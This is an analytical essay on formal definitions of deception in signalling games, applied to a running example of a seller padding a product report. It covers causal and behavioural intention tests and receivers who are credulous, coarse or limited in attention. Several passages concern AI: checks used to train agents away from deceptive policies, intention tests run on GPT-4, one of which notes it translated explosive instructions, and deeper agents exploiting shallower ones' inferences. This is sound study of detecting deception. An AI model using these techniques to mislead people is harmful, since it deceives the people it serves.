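Their main example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. The receiver sees this choice but not the type, and decides whether to attack. The receiver gets 1 for attacking a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender gets 2 if the receiver does not attack. It also gets 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

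In the Nash equilibrium considered here, the sender always defends and the receiver attacks only a sender that retreats. Suppose the sender is weak. It defends, so the receiver doesn't attack. The receiver would have acted the same way if it had observed that the sender was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the sender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the sender is strong.

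Intention depends on a reference policy, an alternative that the sender could have followed. Here the reference policy is the honest one, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. Always defending gives the sender 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 on average, and the honest policy gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the receiver were certain not to attack, the honest policy would give 3, and the sender would prefer it. A weak sender therefore defends to prevent an attack, so it intentionally causes the receiver's decision not to attack.

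The sender also does not share the receiver's belief that it is strong. (The paper's wording is that the sender does not believe it is weak, but "weak" appears to be a slip for "strong".) A weak sender has seen that it is weak, but it defends regardless of what it sees, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type. A sender that always defended would count as not believing it was strong even if it wrongly took itself to be strong.

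The checking algorithm tests these conditions in every setting and reports deception if any setting meets them all. The receiver keeps its Nash policy throughout. Sahbane and colleagues used the check during training to reject deceptive policies. In the war game, a sender trained without the check learned to always defend, while one trained with it learned the honest policy.

### Intention in particular settings

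Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the full intention test. Let π be the policy that the sender follows and π̂ the reference policy. The sender intentionally causes a set of outcomes in a set of settings if

average payoff from π ≤ average payoff from π̂, with those outcomes held in those settings at their values under π

and no smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfies the inequality.

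The requirement that no smaller set is enough excludes side effects and luck. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. In another example, a spy sends signals to lead submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he sent. Ward and colleagues prove that agents can intentionally cause only outcomes that their decisions cause in their own model of the world.

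### A variable for what the buyer processed

The war game has an arrow from the sender's decision to the receiver's, because the receiver sees what the sender does. With the same arrow from report to purchase, the buyer in the product example would know all 100 lines. A buyer who reads ten needs another variable in between, and she decides on the basis of that variable alone:

product → report → what she processed → purchase

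For the ideal receiver, this processing variable is a copy of the report. For the ten-line receiver, it holds ten lines drawn at random, or the whole report if it has fewer than ten lines. The random draw is part of the setting.

The processing variable was constructed for this example and does not come from the papers discussed here. Hammond and colleagues allow for bounded rationality in how an agent chooses its policy. For example, an agent might accept any policy whose average payoff is within ε of the best one's. If the ten-line buyer were treated as seeing the whole report, her policy would require an ε of 0.54, because her average payoff is 0.26 instead of 0.8. That ε measures how much she loses but not which lines she missed, and it would be the same whether she skipped the fault or read about it and bought anyway.

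Other published models limit different abilities. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, let agents be wrong about the game or one another's beliefs, but the ten-line buyer is wrong about neither. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) covers agents who forget what they knew or did at an earlier decision. The players in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) form beliefs through limited inference, which is closer to a limit on computation than on reading.

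### The verdict on the long report

Suppose the buyer buys unless she finds a fault in the lines she processes. At a prior of 0.2, this is the best policy for both receivers, whichever report the sellers of faulty products use. The seller gets 1 for each sale. The proposition is "the product is sound", and the reference policy is to send the short report when the product is faulty. Under either policy, the seller of a sound product sends the usual 100 lines. The table applies the definition to the ten-line receiver.

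| Setting | Probability | Purchase with long report | Purchase with short report | Seller intends purchase | Buyer has false belief | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Faulty, ten lines miss the fault | 0.18 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty, ten lines include the fault | 0.02 | No | No | No | No | No |

The long report gives the seller 0.80 + 0.18 = 0.98 on average, and the short report gives him 0.80. The short report would also give him 0.98 if the purchase were guaranteed in every setting where the ten lines would have missed the fault, but not if it were guaranteed in only some of them. He therefore intentionally causes the purchase in exactly the settings where she misses the fault.

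In those settings the buyer acts as she would if she had observed that the product was sound, and she would have refused it if she had observed that it was faulty. So she falsely believes that it is sound. The seller does not share this belief, because he would have sent a report that listed no fault if the product were sound. All the conditions hold, so this is deception under the definition.

The ideal receiver finds the fault in every long report on a faulty product. Both reports then give the seller 0.80, so choosing the long one does not cause a purchase. She also never believes that a faulty product is sound. The seller therefore does not deceive her under the causal definition.

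By the same test, the seller intends the ten-line buyer to miss the fault as well as to buy. If her processing variable were certain to show no fault in those settings, the short report would again be as profitable as the long one. Ward and colleagues likewise treat the means to an intended end as intended. In their example, a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to acquire the beans and operate the machine.

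Because one setting is enough to establish deception, the long report also deceives a buyer who reads 99 lines. The algorithm would find this by checking every setting, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose even ten lines from a hundred. In this example, symmetry reduces the settings to the rows of the table. Sahbane and colleagues suggest that larger problems might require a random sample of settings. The 99-line buyer misses a fault in 0.2% of cases, so a sample of 1,000 would contain no such case about one time in seven, and the check would miss the deception.

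Ward and colleagues' full test uses the sender's own model of the world, so the seller's model must also include the buyer's limit. A seller who assumes that buyers read everything expects neither report to sell a faulty product. He therefore does not intend the purchase, and his long report is not deceptive even if the buyer misses the fault. If a seller expects buyers to read only ten lines but meets one who reads the whole report, he intends a purchase that does not happen, so he tries to deceive her and fails.

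Ward and colleagues also define intention by behaviour, so that an observer doesn't need to know the sender's model. The observer guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent changes its policy. For example, someone could promise to buy the seller's product whatever the report says, and see whether he switches to the short report. He might not switch if he found both reports equally easy to write. The researchers prove that the behavioural test matches the original definition for an agent that always chooses optimally and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

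In one trial of the behavioural test on GPT-4, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question, so by this test it had intended to get an ambulance called. The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

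The test also doesn't determine where the sender's goal came from, and the definition of deception doesn't require the goal to be the sender's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that no existing experiment has shown that a language model's deceptive goal is its own rather than supplied from outside.

### What counts as observing a fault

The test of the receiver's belief depends on what she would have done had she observed the fault. Without the processing variable, the ten-line buyer counts as having observed it, because the fault is in the report and an arrow runs from the report to her decision. Since she bought anyway, she fails the requirement that observing a fault would have changed her decision. Her failure to read the line would then count as evidence that she holds no false belief, and the long report does not deceive her under this definition.

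The processing variable changes this only if the hypothetical observation bypasses her reading. She would refuse the product if she learned of the fault directly, but if it were reported as one more line in a 100-line report, she would usually miss it and buy. The verdict of deception therefore depends on her learning of the fault directly. It also requires extending her policy to information that she never receives in the game, since reading ten lines can never prove a product sound. The war game needs the same extension, because the receiver there never observes the sender's type.

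Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, show how causal work usually avoids this problem. They define honesty with a related kind of diagram and assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Under this assumption, the buyer knows every line if she observes the report itself, but the assumption is harmless if she observes only the ten lines, because she is right about those.

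One of their examples comes close to a limit on processing. A person and an AI system both receive a drone's laser measurements, but the person cannot interpret them. Friedl and colleagues treat the shapes of the surrounding objects as unobserved by both, and suggest that the AI system guesses them better because it has a better model of the world. They mention that an agent might instead be better at mathematics or have more computing power, but they set this aside and assume that every agent makes the best use of its model. The example could therefore cover a buyer who does not know what a technical term implies, but not one who never reached line 73 or one who has all the figures and cannot add them up.

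### Acting on the prior

A buyer who reads nothing gives each product the prior 20% chance of being faulty and buys it, but she would have refused a product that she had observed to be faulty. The behavioural test therefore counts her as believing that every product is sound. This result depends on her payoffs as well as her probabilities. Suppose two buyers both put the probability of a fault at 0.278. One would lose 3 from a faulty product, so she refuses it and counts as believing that it is faulty. The other would lose only 1, so she buys it and counts as believing that it is sound. Because this definition infers beliefs from actions, it cannot keep beliefs apart from payoffs, as Sobel does.

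The intention condition prevents some odd verdicts that would otherwise follow. A buyer who reads nothing buys whichever report the seller sends. The seller therefore cannot cause the purchase by choosing the long report, so he does not deceive her. At a prior of 0.2, he deceives buyers by sending the long report if they read between 1 and 99 lines, but not if they read none or all of it.

It is less clear whether the ten-line buyer, who reads a little and would have bought anyway, was deceived. The long report kept her from learning something that would have stopped her. The war game has the same structure. Every sender defends, so defending carries no information, and the receiver's belief that the sender is strong stays at the prior of 0.9. The receiver would have left the sender alone without any signal. Measured against the prior, a weak sender has left the receiver uninformed but has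 not misled it. The causal definition counts this as deception because its benchmark is the honest policy, under which a weak sender would have revealed itself.

Sahbane and colleagues' second game is a clearer case of misleading. The receiver bets on a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, after hearing the sender's report. One time in ten, the sender gains more from a bet on the next number up, with 0 following 2, and reports that number instead of the true one. The receiver does best by always betting on the reported number. A false report lowers the receiver's probability for the true number from 1/3 to 0.1, so it misleads even compared with the prior.

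The choice of reference policy can change whether the long report counts as deceptive. Suppose the seller could also send no report, and the buyer kept to her policy of buying unless she found a fault. She would buy every faulty product if he sent no report, and nine in ten if he sent the long one. If sending no report is the reference policy, the long report gains the seller nothing, so he does not intend the purchase and does not deceive her.

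### A receiver who cannot respond

Sahbane and colleagues hold the receiver's policy fixed because opportunities for deception are rare in their games, so the receiver still does best to trust the signal. They list this as a simplifying assumption. In the war game, the assumption holds as long as fewer than half of senders are weak. If more were weak, a receiver who knew that all weak senders defended would attack.

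Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes made after agents have chosen their policies from changes that agents know about when they choose. In their job-market example, a firm treats a university education as a sign that a worker is hard-working. If a lottery decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, education no longer indicates hard work, and the firm's best policy is to hire everyone. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its old policy. Checking a sender against a fixed receiver is like introducing the lottery without telling the firm, because the receiver's policy stays the same.

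At a prior of 0.2, telling the buyer that all sellers of faulty products use the long report makes no difference, because she buys after ten clean lines either way. At a prior of 0.3, telling her changes the verdict. If she keeps buying unless she finds a fault, the long report deceives her as before. If she knows that all sellers of faulty products use it, she refuses even after ten clean lines, so there is no sale and the definition no longer counts the report as deception.

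The right verdict depends on whether one seller changes his behaviour or all of them do. At a prior of 0.3, the buyer does best to buy after ten clean lines as long as no more than about 86% of the sellers of faulty products use the long report. Below that level, a single seller who switches to the long report has almost no effect on her best policy. Holding her policy fixed therefore gives the right answer for him, but not for a practice that all sellers adopt and she knows about.

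A buyer who responds to the practice can still lose from it. If she buys after seeing ten clean lines, every seller of a faulty product prefers the long report, so at a prior of 0.3 she buys nothing in any equilibrium. Her only false beliefs are then about sound products, which she treats as faulty. No seller intends those beliefs, so under the definition this is not deception. Yet her payoff is 0, and it would be 0.7 if the sellers of faulty products used the short report.

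## Receivers who misjudge the sender's strategy

The ten-line buyer reads too little, but she knows exactly what sellers of faulty products do. Because she knows this, no strategy can on average lower her belief in the true state below her prior. Many receivers who read every line but are wrong about how the sender chooses his messages lose this protection. The models of such receivers are from published work, but the verdicts drawn from them and the calculations for the faulty product are new.

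### Credulous receivers

A credulous receiver knows what a message means and takes it to be true. She rules out every state in which the message would be false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

µ(state | message) = P(state) / P(message is true), if the message is true in that state, and 0 otherwise

The sender's strategy does not appear in the formula. Sobel's receiver who takes statements literally is of this kind.

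If such a receiver reads all of the long report, she reaches the line that states the fault, believes it and does not buy. Every definition therefore gives the same result as for the ideal receiver. Trusting the seller does not harm her because both of his reports are true.

The receiver's credulity matters once the seller can lie. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 0.3 and every seller of a faulty product reports that it has no fault. The ideal receiver knows this, so her belief in a fault stays at 0.3 and she refuses to buy. The credulous receiver's belief drops to zero and she buys everything, for an average payoff of 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. If deception is measured against the prior, the lie deceives only the credulous receiver. Under Sobel's definition, it also deceives the ideal receiver if she would have believed an admission of the fault, because the admission would have raised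 her belief to 1.

Misjudging the strategy and failing to process the message are separate limits, and they do more damage together. Suppose a buyer reads ten lines and also assumes that sellers of faulty products always send the short report. Ten clean lines then make her certain that the product is sound. Her average belief in a fault after a long report on a faulty product is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, below the prior of 0.2. The table compares her with the ten-line buyer who knows that all these sellers send the long report. The verdicts are averages over the lines she might read, except under the causal definition, where the verdict depends on whether the report deceives her in any setting.

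| Definition | Prior 0.2, knows the strategy | Prior 0.2, expects short reports | Prior 0.3, knows the strategy | Prior 0.3, expects short reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel, deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skyrms, with the lines she reads as the signal | No | No | No | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, regret in payoff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, belief misalignment | No | Yes | No | Yes |
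| Causal definition | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Skyrms's definition gives the same result whatever the receiver expects of senders. Under Lang and colleagues' definition, deception occurred only when the buyer's beliefs stayed the same under both policies, and such a buyer is wrong about at least one of the policies.

The credulous model has gaps too. It gives no belief after two contradictory messages, since no state makes both true. It also does not cover fragments well. Ten clean lines do not assert that the product is sound, so a strictly literal reader learns only that any fault lies elsewhere. To conclude more, she needs a view about what sellers do, which is why the buyer in the table had to hold a mistaken view to be misled.

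### Coarse inference

People usually know something about how others behave, but often only on average. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) builds on this idea and defines deception as choosing actions to induce erroneous inferences and take advantage of them.

One of their examples is the belief that a person who looks you in the eye is unlikely to be manipulative. In the example, honest people like eye contact and always make it. Manipulative people slightly dislike it and make it only when they have something to gain. Suppose that 40% of people are honest and that there is something to gain in one conversation in ten. A listener who knows only how often each kind of person makes eye contact overall will put the probability of honesty at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.87 after seeing it. But when there is something to gain, everyone makes eye contact, so the correct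 probability is 0.4.

The listener's error comes from grouping. She puts all conversations into what Ettinger and Jehiel call an analogy class, a set of situations over which a player knows only the average behaviour. A strategy profile is an equilibrium in their sense if it meets three conditions:

- each player does the best he or she can, given the behaviour expected of the others and beliefs about what type of person they are;
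- the expectation for each analogy class equals the true average behaviour in it;
- beliefs about types follow from those expectations by Bayes' rule.

Jehiel, in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives the average in the second condition as

β(class) = Σ P(s) × σ(s) / Σ P(s)

Here s runs over the situations in the class, P(s) is the probability of reaching s, and σ(s) is what the other player does there. The receiver is therefore right about the sender's average behavior across the class, but she wrongly expects that average in every situation.

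The formula weights situations by how often they arise, regardless of how much is at stake. Suppose a sender reports one of two equally likely states in each of 20 periods. He shares the receiver's interests in 19 of them and has opposite interests in the one important period, so he tells the truth 19 times and lies once. A receiver who pools all the periods believes each report with probability 0.95. This is an equilibrium because her average is correct and, given her trust, he does best to lie exactly when their interests conflict. Her trust would still be 0.95 if the important period mattered a thousand times as much as the others. If a correct guess is worth 1 in an ordinary period and *w* in the important one, she earns 19 by trusting him and would earn 9.5 + *w*/2 on average by ignoring him, so she would do better to ignore him once *w* exceeds 19.

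In the important period, the lie lowers her belief in the true state from 0.5 to 0.05, whereas the truth would have raised it to 0.95. The lie is therefore deceptive by Sobel's standard and by any definition that compares her belief with the prior. An ideal receiver would treat that period separately, and the sender could then do no better than to send messages at random. Her belief would stay at 0.5 whatever he sent, so there would be no deception under any definition. Under Skyrms's definition, the result depends on which periods are used to calculate the probabilities. Over all 20 periods, the false message lowers the probability of the true state to 0.05, so it misleads. In the important period alone, the message always names the wrong state, so it reveals the right one and does not mislead.

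Pooling can also explain why a buyer would expect short reports. Suppose sellers of faulty products use the short report in 19 markets out of 20 and the long one in the market where she is buying. If she knows only the overall rate, then after ten clean lines she puts the probability of a fault at 0.009/0.809, or about 0.01, although the correct figure for her market is still 0.184.

Ettinger and Jehiel's definition classifies the long report differently because it compares the receiver's inference with the correct inference from what she observed. The ten-line buyer who knows the seller's strategy correctly infers 0.184, so the seller does not deceive her even when she misses the fault. He deceives the buyer who infers 0.01 if he chose the long report to exploit her mistake.

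### Taking a person for someone else

Receivers may also try to work out what kind of sender they are dealing with. In Ettinger and Jehiel's monitoring game, an employee first works or shirks while the employer watches. The employer then decides whether to control him or leave him alone for two more periods. Employees work when controlled and shirk when left alone. Controlling him gives her a payoff of 2. Leaving him alone gives her 3 if he works in both periods, 2 if he works in one and 0 if he works in neither.

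Two-thirds of employees do not see that their early behaviour affects whether the employer controls them. They shirk at first, she controls them, and they then work twice, so they work two-thirds of the time. The remaining third are strategic. They work at first, she leaves them alone, and they then shirk twice, so they work one-third of the time. The employer knows how often each type works overall, but not how this depends on the situation.

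When she sees an employee work at the start, she puts the probability that he is one of the harder-working majority at

(2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 0.8

The true probability is zero, because only strategic employees work at the start. But by working, the strategic employee passes for one of the majority. She expects 2.02 from leaving him alone, slightly more than the 2 from control, so she leaves him alone and gets 0.

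Her belief in the truth, that he is strategic, falls from 1/3 to 1/5 every time she meets such an employee. An ideal receiver's belief in the truth could not fall on average. Jehiel makes the same comparison for a related game. In standard models of reputation, an agent's average success at passing for another type can only decline over time, whereas a coarse receiver can become steadily more convinced of the wrong type. Definitions that use the prior as their benchmark therefore start to classify cases like this as deception.

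*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), the published version of the theory, applies it to bargaining. In the example, as Jehiel describes it, the seller of a house admits to small heating problems, which makes him seem honest. The buyer is then more inclined to believe his claim that somebody else wants the house. The admission is true and informative about the heating, but he makes it to mislead her about his honesty.

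The theory's weak point is the choice of analogy classes. Jehiel writes that nearly all applications so far take them as given. He gives three reasons a receiver might use coarse classes: she gets only aggregate statistics, she notices only some features of past cases, or she simplifies in order to learn faster. Each is plausible, but whether the sender counts as deceiving her can depend on which classes she uses. In the 20-period example, the receiver's trust in the important period would be 0.8 if she pooled it with only four others, and the sender could not mislead her at all if she kept it separate.

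### Cursed equilibrium and coarse thinking

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, model a receiver who underestimates how far other people's actions depend on what they know. With weight χ, she treats the sender's message as unrelated to the state. Her belief is then a mixture of her prior and the correct posterior:

χ × P(state) + (1 − χ) × µ(state | message)

At χ = 1 she is fully cursed and learns nothing from the sender's choice of message. Jehiel shows that in games with a single round of moves, full cursedness is the special case of analogy-based expectations in which each player groups situations by her own private information. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that cursed equilibrium does not allow for their kind of deception, because it applies to games in which players do not update their beliefs as play proceeds.

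The model also applies to silence. In Little's example, sellers can prove a quality uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If sellers below some quality *t* stay silent, a buyer with cursedness χ values a silent seller's product at χ/2 + (1 − χ)*t*/2. The seller at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *t* equals this value, and solving gives *t* = χ/(1 + χ). If the buyer is ideal (χ = 0), every seller discloses. If she is fully cursed (χ = 1), the bottom half of sellers stay silent, and she pays 1/2 for products worth 1/4 on average.

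Silence is deceptive here by Sobel's definition, since each silent seller could have proved his quality. It is not deceptive by definitions that use the prior, because a fully cursed buyer still holds the prior after silence. More generally, a cursed receiver's belief mixes the correct posterior with the prior, so the average belief in the true state cannot fall below the prior. Credulous and coarse receivers can lose this protection. Cursed receivers learn too little from the sender's behaviour, while the employer in the monitoring game learned something false from it.

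Credulous and fully cursed receivers respond the same way to silence but differently to lies. A fully cursed receiver ignores an unverifiable claim that a product is sound, while a credulous one believes it.

The model in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) is closer to Ettinger and Jehiel's theory, and Jehiel lists it among the applications of analogy-based expectations to signalling. People in this model sort situations into categories and interpret a message the same way throughout a category, so a message that is informative in one situation also affects beliefs in another where it is uninformative. The standard example is a shampoo advertised as containing silk. It did contain silk, but silk does nothing for hair.

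A strictly credulous customer would believe that the shampoo contains silk but conclude nothing about her hair. A coarse thinker carries over the association between silk and softness, so she thinks better of the shampoo. If the shampoo is no better than others, a true statement that she fully understood has left her with a less accurate belief than her prior. The sender in this model can also influence which category the receiver uses, whereas Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers have fixed analogy classes.

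### An experiment with a key period

In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (2016), Ettinger and Jehiel tested their theory on students in Paris. A sender and a receiver played 20 periods together. In each, the sender saw whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent a message naming one of those values. The receiver chose a number between 0 and 1, earning more the closer it was to the state, and then learned whether the message had been true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

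One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the true state. These human senders had to lie about 10 times in 20 periods but could choose when. Receivers knew the proportion of computers and the average rate of lying, but not what the human senders were paid for.

The tactic is to tell the truth for four periods and lie in the fifth. A coarse receiver expects human senders to lie half the time in every period, so each true message makes her more confident that she faces a computer. The probability she assigns to a lie falls from 0.40 in the first period to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and then 0.10 in the fifth. In the equilibrium that Ettinger and Jehiel fit to the data, the correct probability for the fifth period is 0.5, because strategic senders wait until then to lie.

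Human senders used the tactic 27.5% of the time, compared with about 15% in the sequential equilibrium for fully rational players. Senders who used it earned 362 points over the first five periods, while those who lied earlier earned 297. In the sequential equilibrium, every tactic that senders use should earn the same number of points.

Among the 125 cases in which a receiver had seen no lie before the key period, 59% showed the coarse pattern of growing trust up to and including that period. In another 24%, the receiver grew more trusting for four periods and then became cautious. Over the first five periods, coarse receivers earned 627 points on average and cautious ones 701. Always choosing 0.5 would have earned 675, so by the standard of regret against the prior, coarse receivers did worse than if they had ignored every message.

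In the fitted equilibrium, the lie in the key period leaves the coarse receiver with a belief of 0.1 in the true state, while the truth would have left her at 0.9. The rational receiver's belief is 0.5 after either message, so the lie does not deceive her about the state, even by Sobel's definition. But the four true messages do deceive her about the sender. They lower her probability that he is human to 0.54, while an early lie would have raised it to 1. The same four messages lower the coarse receiver's probability to 0.2.

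*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), the published version, reports that senders used the tactic roughly 25% of the time across several variants, and that the results fit a model in which three-quarters of subjects reason coarsely. The working paper estimates that share from the senders' behaviour. If a quarter of senders are rational and always use the tactic, and the rest lie at random and happen to produce it one time in 32, it would appear 27% of the time. The receivers' behaviour is a partial check on the estimate, since 24% of them were cautious, although 17% fitted neither pattern.

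The causal definition would treat the two groups of senders differently. In the model, a coarse sender does not think his messages affect the receiver's decisions, so he cannot intend to cause those decisions, even if he happens to tell four truths and then a lie. Under this definition, about one in twelve uses of the tactic is not deception.

Other versions of the experiment give the theory mixed support:

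| Version | Tactic predicted by sequential equilibrium | Tactic observed | Receivers with coarse pattern | Cautious receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15% | 27.5% | 59% | 24% |
| One sender in ten is a computer | 7.5% | 25% | 52% | 25% |
| Key period counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% | 52% | 30% |
| Game ends after the key period | 15% | 5% | 56–58% | 18% |

If everyone were rational, reducing the number of computers would make the tactic much rarer, but it hardly reduced the tactic's use. With the heavier key period, the observed rate was close to the rational prediction, but it was lower than in the main version, whereas the rational theory predicts a rise. When the game stopped after five periods, senders almost abandoned the tactic. Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation for this.

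Experience also reduced the errors. In sessions where receivers knew that human senders had opposite interests, 53% showed the coarse pattern in the first two rounds and 32% in the last three. By then, senders no longer gained from the tactic. In the main version, receivers who had already encountered the tactic were more likely to become cautious.

Receivers in the data almost never appeared fully credulous. Even in the first period, they put the probability of a lie at about 0.32, and after seeing a lie they raised their estimate to close to 0.5.

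### Limited depth of reasoning

Level-k models explain misjudgement by the number of steps people think ahead. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, a level-1 player responds as well as possible to level 0, and so on. When Ettinger and Jehiel apply this to their experiment, they assume that level-0 receivers believe every message and level-0 senders lie at random. Level-1 receivers then behave exactly like coarse receivers. Level-2 receivers expect human senders to wait until the key period to lie, and put the probability of a lie there at 0.8. Almost no receivers in the experiment behaved like level-2 receivers. Ettinger and Jehiel also note that existing level-k theories do not specify how a player should revise her beliefs after seeing something her level rules out.

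Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, mixes players who follow fixed rules with fully rational ones. One player sends the other a message about what he intends to do, and they then play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. His example is the 1944 Normandy landing, which the Allies prepared by feigning an attack on Calais. As Ettinger and Jehiel summarise the results, if there are enough rule-followers, rational players exploit them and earn more than the value of the game, which is the payoff each side can guarantee itself. If there are too few rule-followers, everyone earns that value. Rational players never earn less, because they know how common each kind of player is and what each does.

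Coarse players have no such guarantee. In a zero-sum game that Ettinger and Jehiel construct, a coarse player loses 10 over two rounds, although she could have limited her expected loss to 7.8. Her opponent's first move makes her think he is probably a predictable type. She relies on that belief in the second round, and he exploits it.

Ettinger and Jehiel conclude that receivers like Crawford's rational players cannot be deceived. This is true by their definition, since such receivers make no erroneous inferences, but not by every definition. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 0.3, a third of sellers always tell the truth, and the others falsely claim that their faulty products are sound. A rational buyer who knows all this, on being told that a product is sound, puts the probability of a fault at 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 and buys. She gains 0.1 on average because some sellers are honest.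 Yet whenever a seller lies to her, her belief ends up further from the truth than her prior was, and she buys a faulty product. Sobel's definition and the causal one both count this as deception. If only one seller in ten were honest, her belief after the claim would be 0.28 and she would refuse, while a credulous buyer would still buy and lose 0.11 on average.

Artificial agents can have the same limit on depth. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby et al., 2024) describes agents that model each other's reasoning to a fixed depth. The simplest agents react to what happens without modelling anyone. An agent of depth 0 assumes its partner is one of these and tries to infer the partner's preferences from the partner's actions. An agent of depth 1 assumes its partner has depth 0, and can therefore predict what that partner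 will infer.

A shallow agent can reach a false belief even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly. It starts with a list of possible partners, all simpler than itself. After each action, it raises the probability of the candidates who were likely to act that way and lowers the rest. A deeper partner is not on the list, so the agent attributes that partner's actions to someone simpler. The deeper partner can predict this explanation and choose actions that lead the agent to one that suits the partner. More evidence may not help, because the agent only compares the candidates with one another, and the best of them may still be wrong.

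The product example shows the effect with a single message. Suppose a ten-line buyer thinks that, out of habit, half the sellers of faulty products send the short report and half send the long one. A seller who foresees this always sends the long report. At a prior of 0.3, ten clean lines lower her belief in a fault to 0.16 and she buys, although the correct belief is 0.278 and she should refuse. Her average payoff across all products is 0.7 − 3 × 0.27 = −0.11, compared with 0 if she ignored the report. When the product is faulty, her average belief in a fault falls from 0.3 to 0.25. The long report now deceives her by regret, by belief misalignment and by the causal definition, although it did not deceive her by any of the three at this prior when she knew the seller's strategy.

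Alon and colleagues argue that agents cannot in general reason correctly about others who reason more deeply than they do, but the buyer does not always need to. If she reads all 100 lines, she finds the fault however deeply the seller has thought about her. If she reads only ten, she could correct her estimate using records of which reports came with products that later proved faulty, without modelling the seller's reasoning.

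## Receivers with limited attention

The buyer who reads only ten lines would read the same ten whether a faulty product cost her 3 or 3,000, but most people read more when more is at stake. Economists therefore use two kinds of model, one in which the receiver has a fixed capacity for attention and another in which attention takes effort and she chooses how much to give. The sender can influence what she attends to in both models, but he can influence how much attention she gives only in the second.

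The models in this section are published, but none of them defines deception. The verdicts, and all calculations for the faulty product, are new.

### Flooding a fixed capacity

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models communication as a joint effort between seller and buyer. The buyer considers an offer that benefits her with probability α and harms her otherwise. Her chance of learning which it is rises with the seller's effort to explain the offer and with her own attention to it. Her total attention is fixed, so giving more to one topic leaves less for others.

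Whether the seller wants the buyer's attention depends on what she would do without it. With the payoffs of the product example, she buys without reading if α is above 0.75, so reading could only lose him the sale. This is the case at a prior fault probability of 0.2, where α is 0.8, and the seller prefers that she not read. At a prior of 0.3, α is below 0.75 and she won't buy without reading, so he needs her to read.

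In the version with many sellers, they all need the buyer's attention. Each can pay to send a cue, which is verifiable information about how promising his offer is. She can pay to read cues, and then examines at most two offers closely. When cues are expensive, only sellers with promising offers send them, so she can pick any two of those sellers without reading their cues. As cues become cheaper, sellers with poor offers send them too, and she has to read cues to avoid those offers. When cues cost almost nothing, poor offers are so common that she stops reading and picks at random. In what Persson calls information overload, the buyer receives more information, processes less of it and ends up worse off.

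It is hard to call any one of these sellers a deceiver, because the buyer's chance of finding a good offer would barely change if one seller with a poor offer withdrew. Sobel's definition compares one sender's message with the other messages that sender could have sent, so it does not cover harm that thousands of senders do together.

A single seller can create the same overload on purpose. Suppose the buyer would buy the product without reading about it, and the product has one aspect that affects her payoff and any number of others that don't. She can't tell in advance which aspect matters and may not know that it exists. If no rule requires him to disclose it, the seller doesn't mention it. Grossman's buyer would assume the worst from this silence, but a buyer who doesn't know there is anything to disclose has no reason to.

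Suppose a law makes the seller disclose the relevant aspect, and he complies but surrounds it with true statements about irrelevant ones. The less effort these take to produce, the more he adds. If the buyer can examine two aspects and picks them at random from the relevant one and *n* irrelevant ones, she finds the relevant one with probability 2/(*n* + 1). With the product's payoffs, and assuming that examining the relevant aspect always reveals any fault, her average payoff is 0.2 without the mandate, 0.8 if the seller discloses the relevant aspect alone, and 0.212 if he adds 99 irrelevant ones.

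The mandate would help a buyer with unlimited attention, because she would examine everything and find the fault. It would barely help a buyer with limited attention, even though Persson assumes that sellers communicate only truthful information. Persson's seller, unlike Milgrom's salesman, may report more than the buyer can absorb.

The long report in the product example only adds 99 lines of filler to the short report, so it is again deceptive under Sobel's definition whenever the buyer misses the fault. Persson's seller, however, does not know whether the aspect he must disclose is good or bad for the buyer. He can still deceive under the causal definition, which only requires that he does not believe the product is good. He would have sent the same filler if he had observed that it was bad, so by the behavioural test he does not believe it is good.

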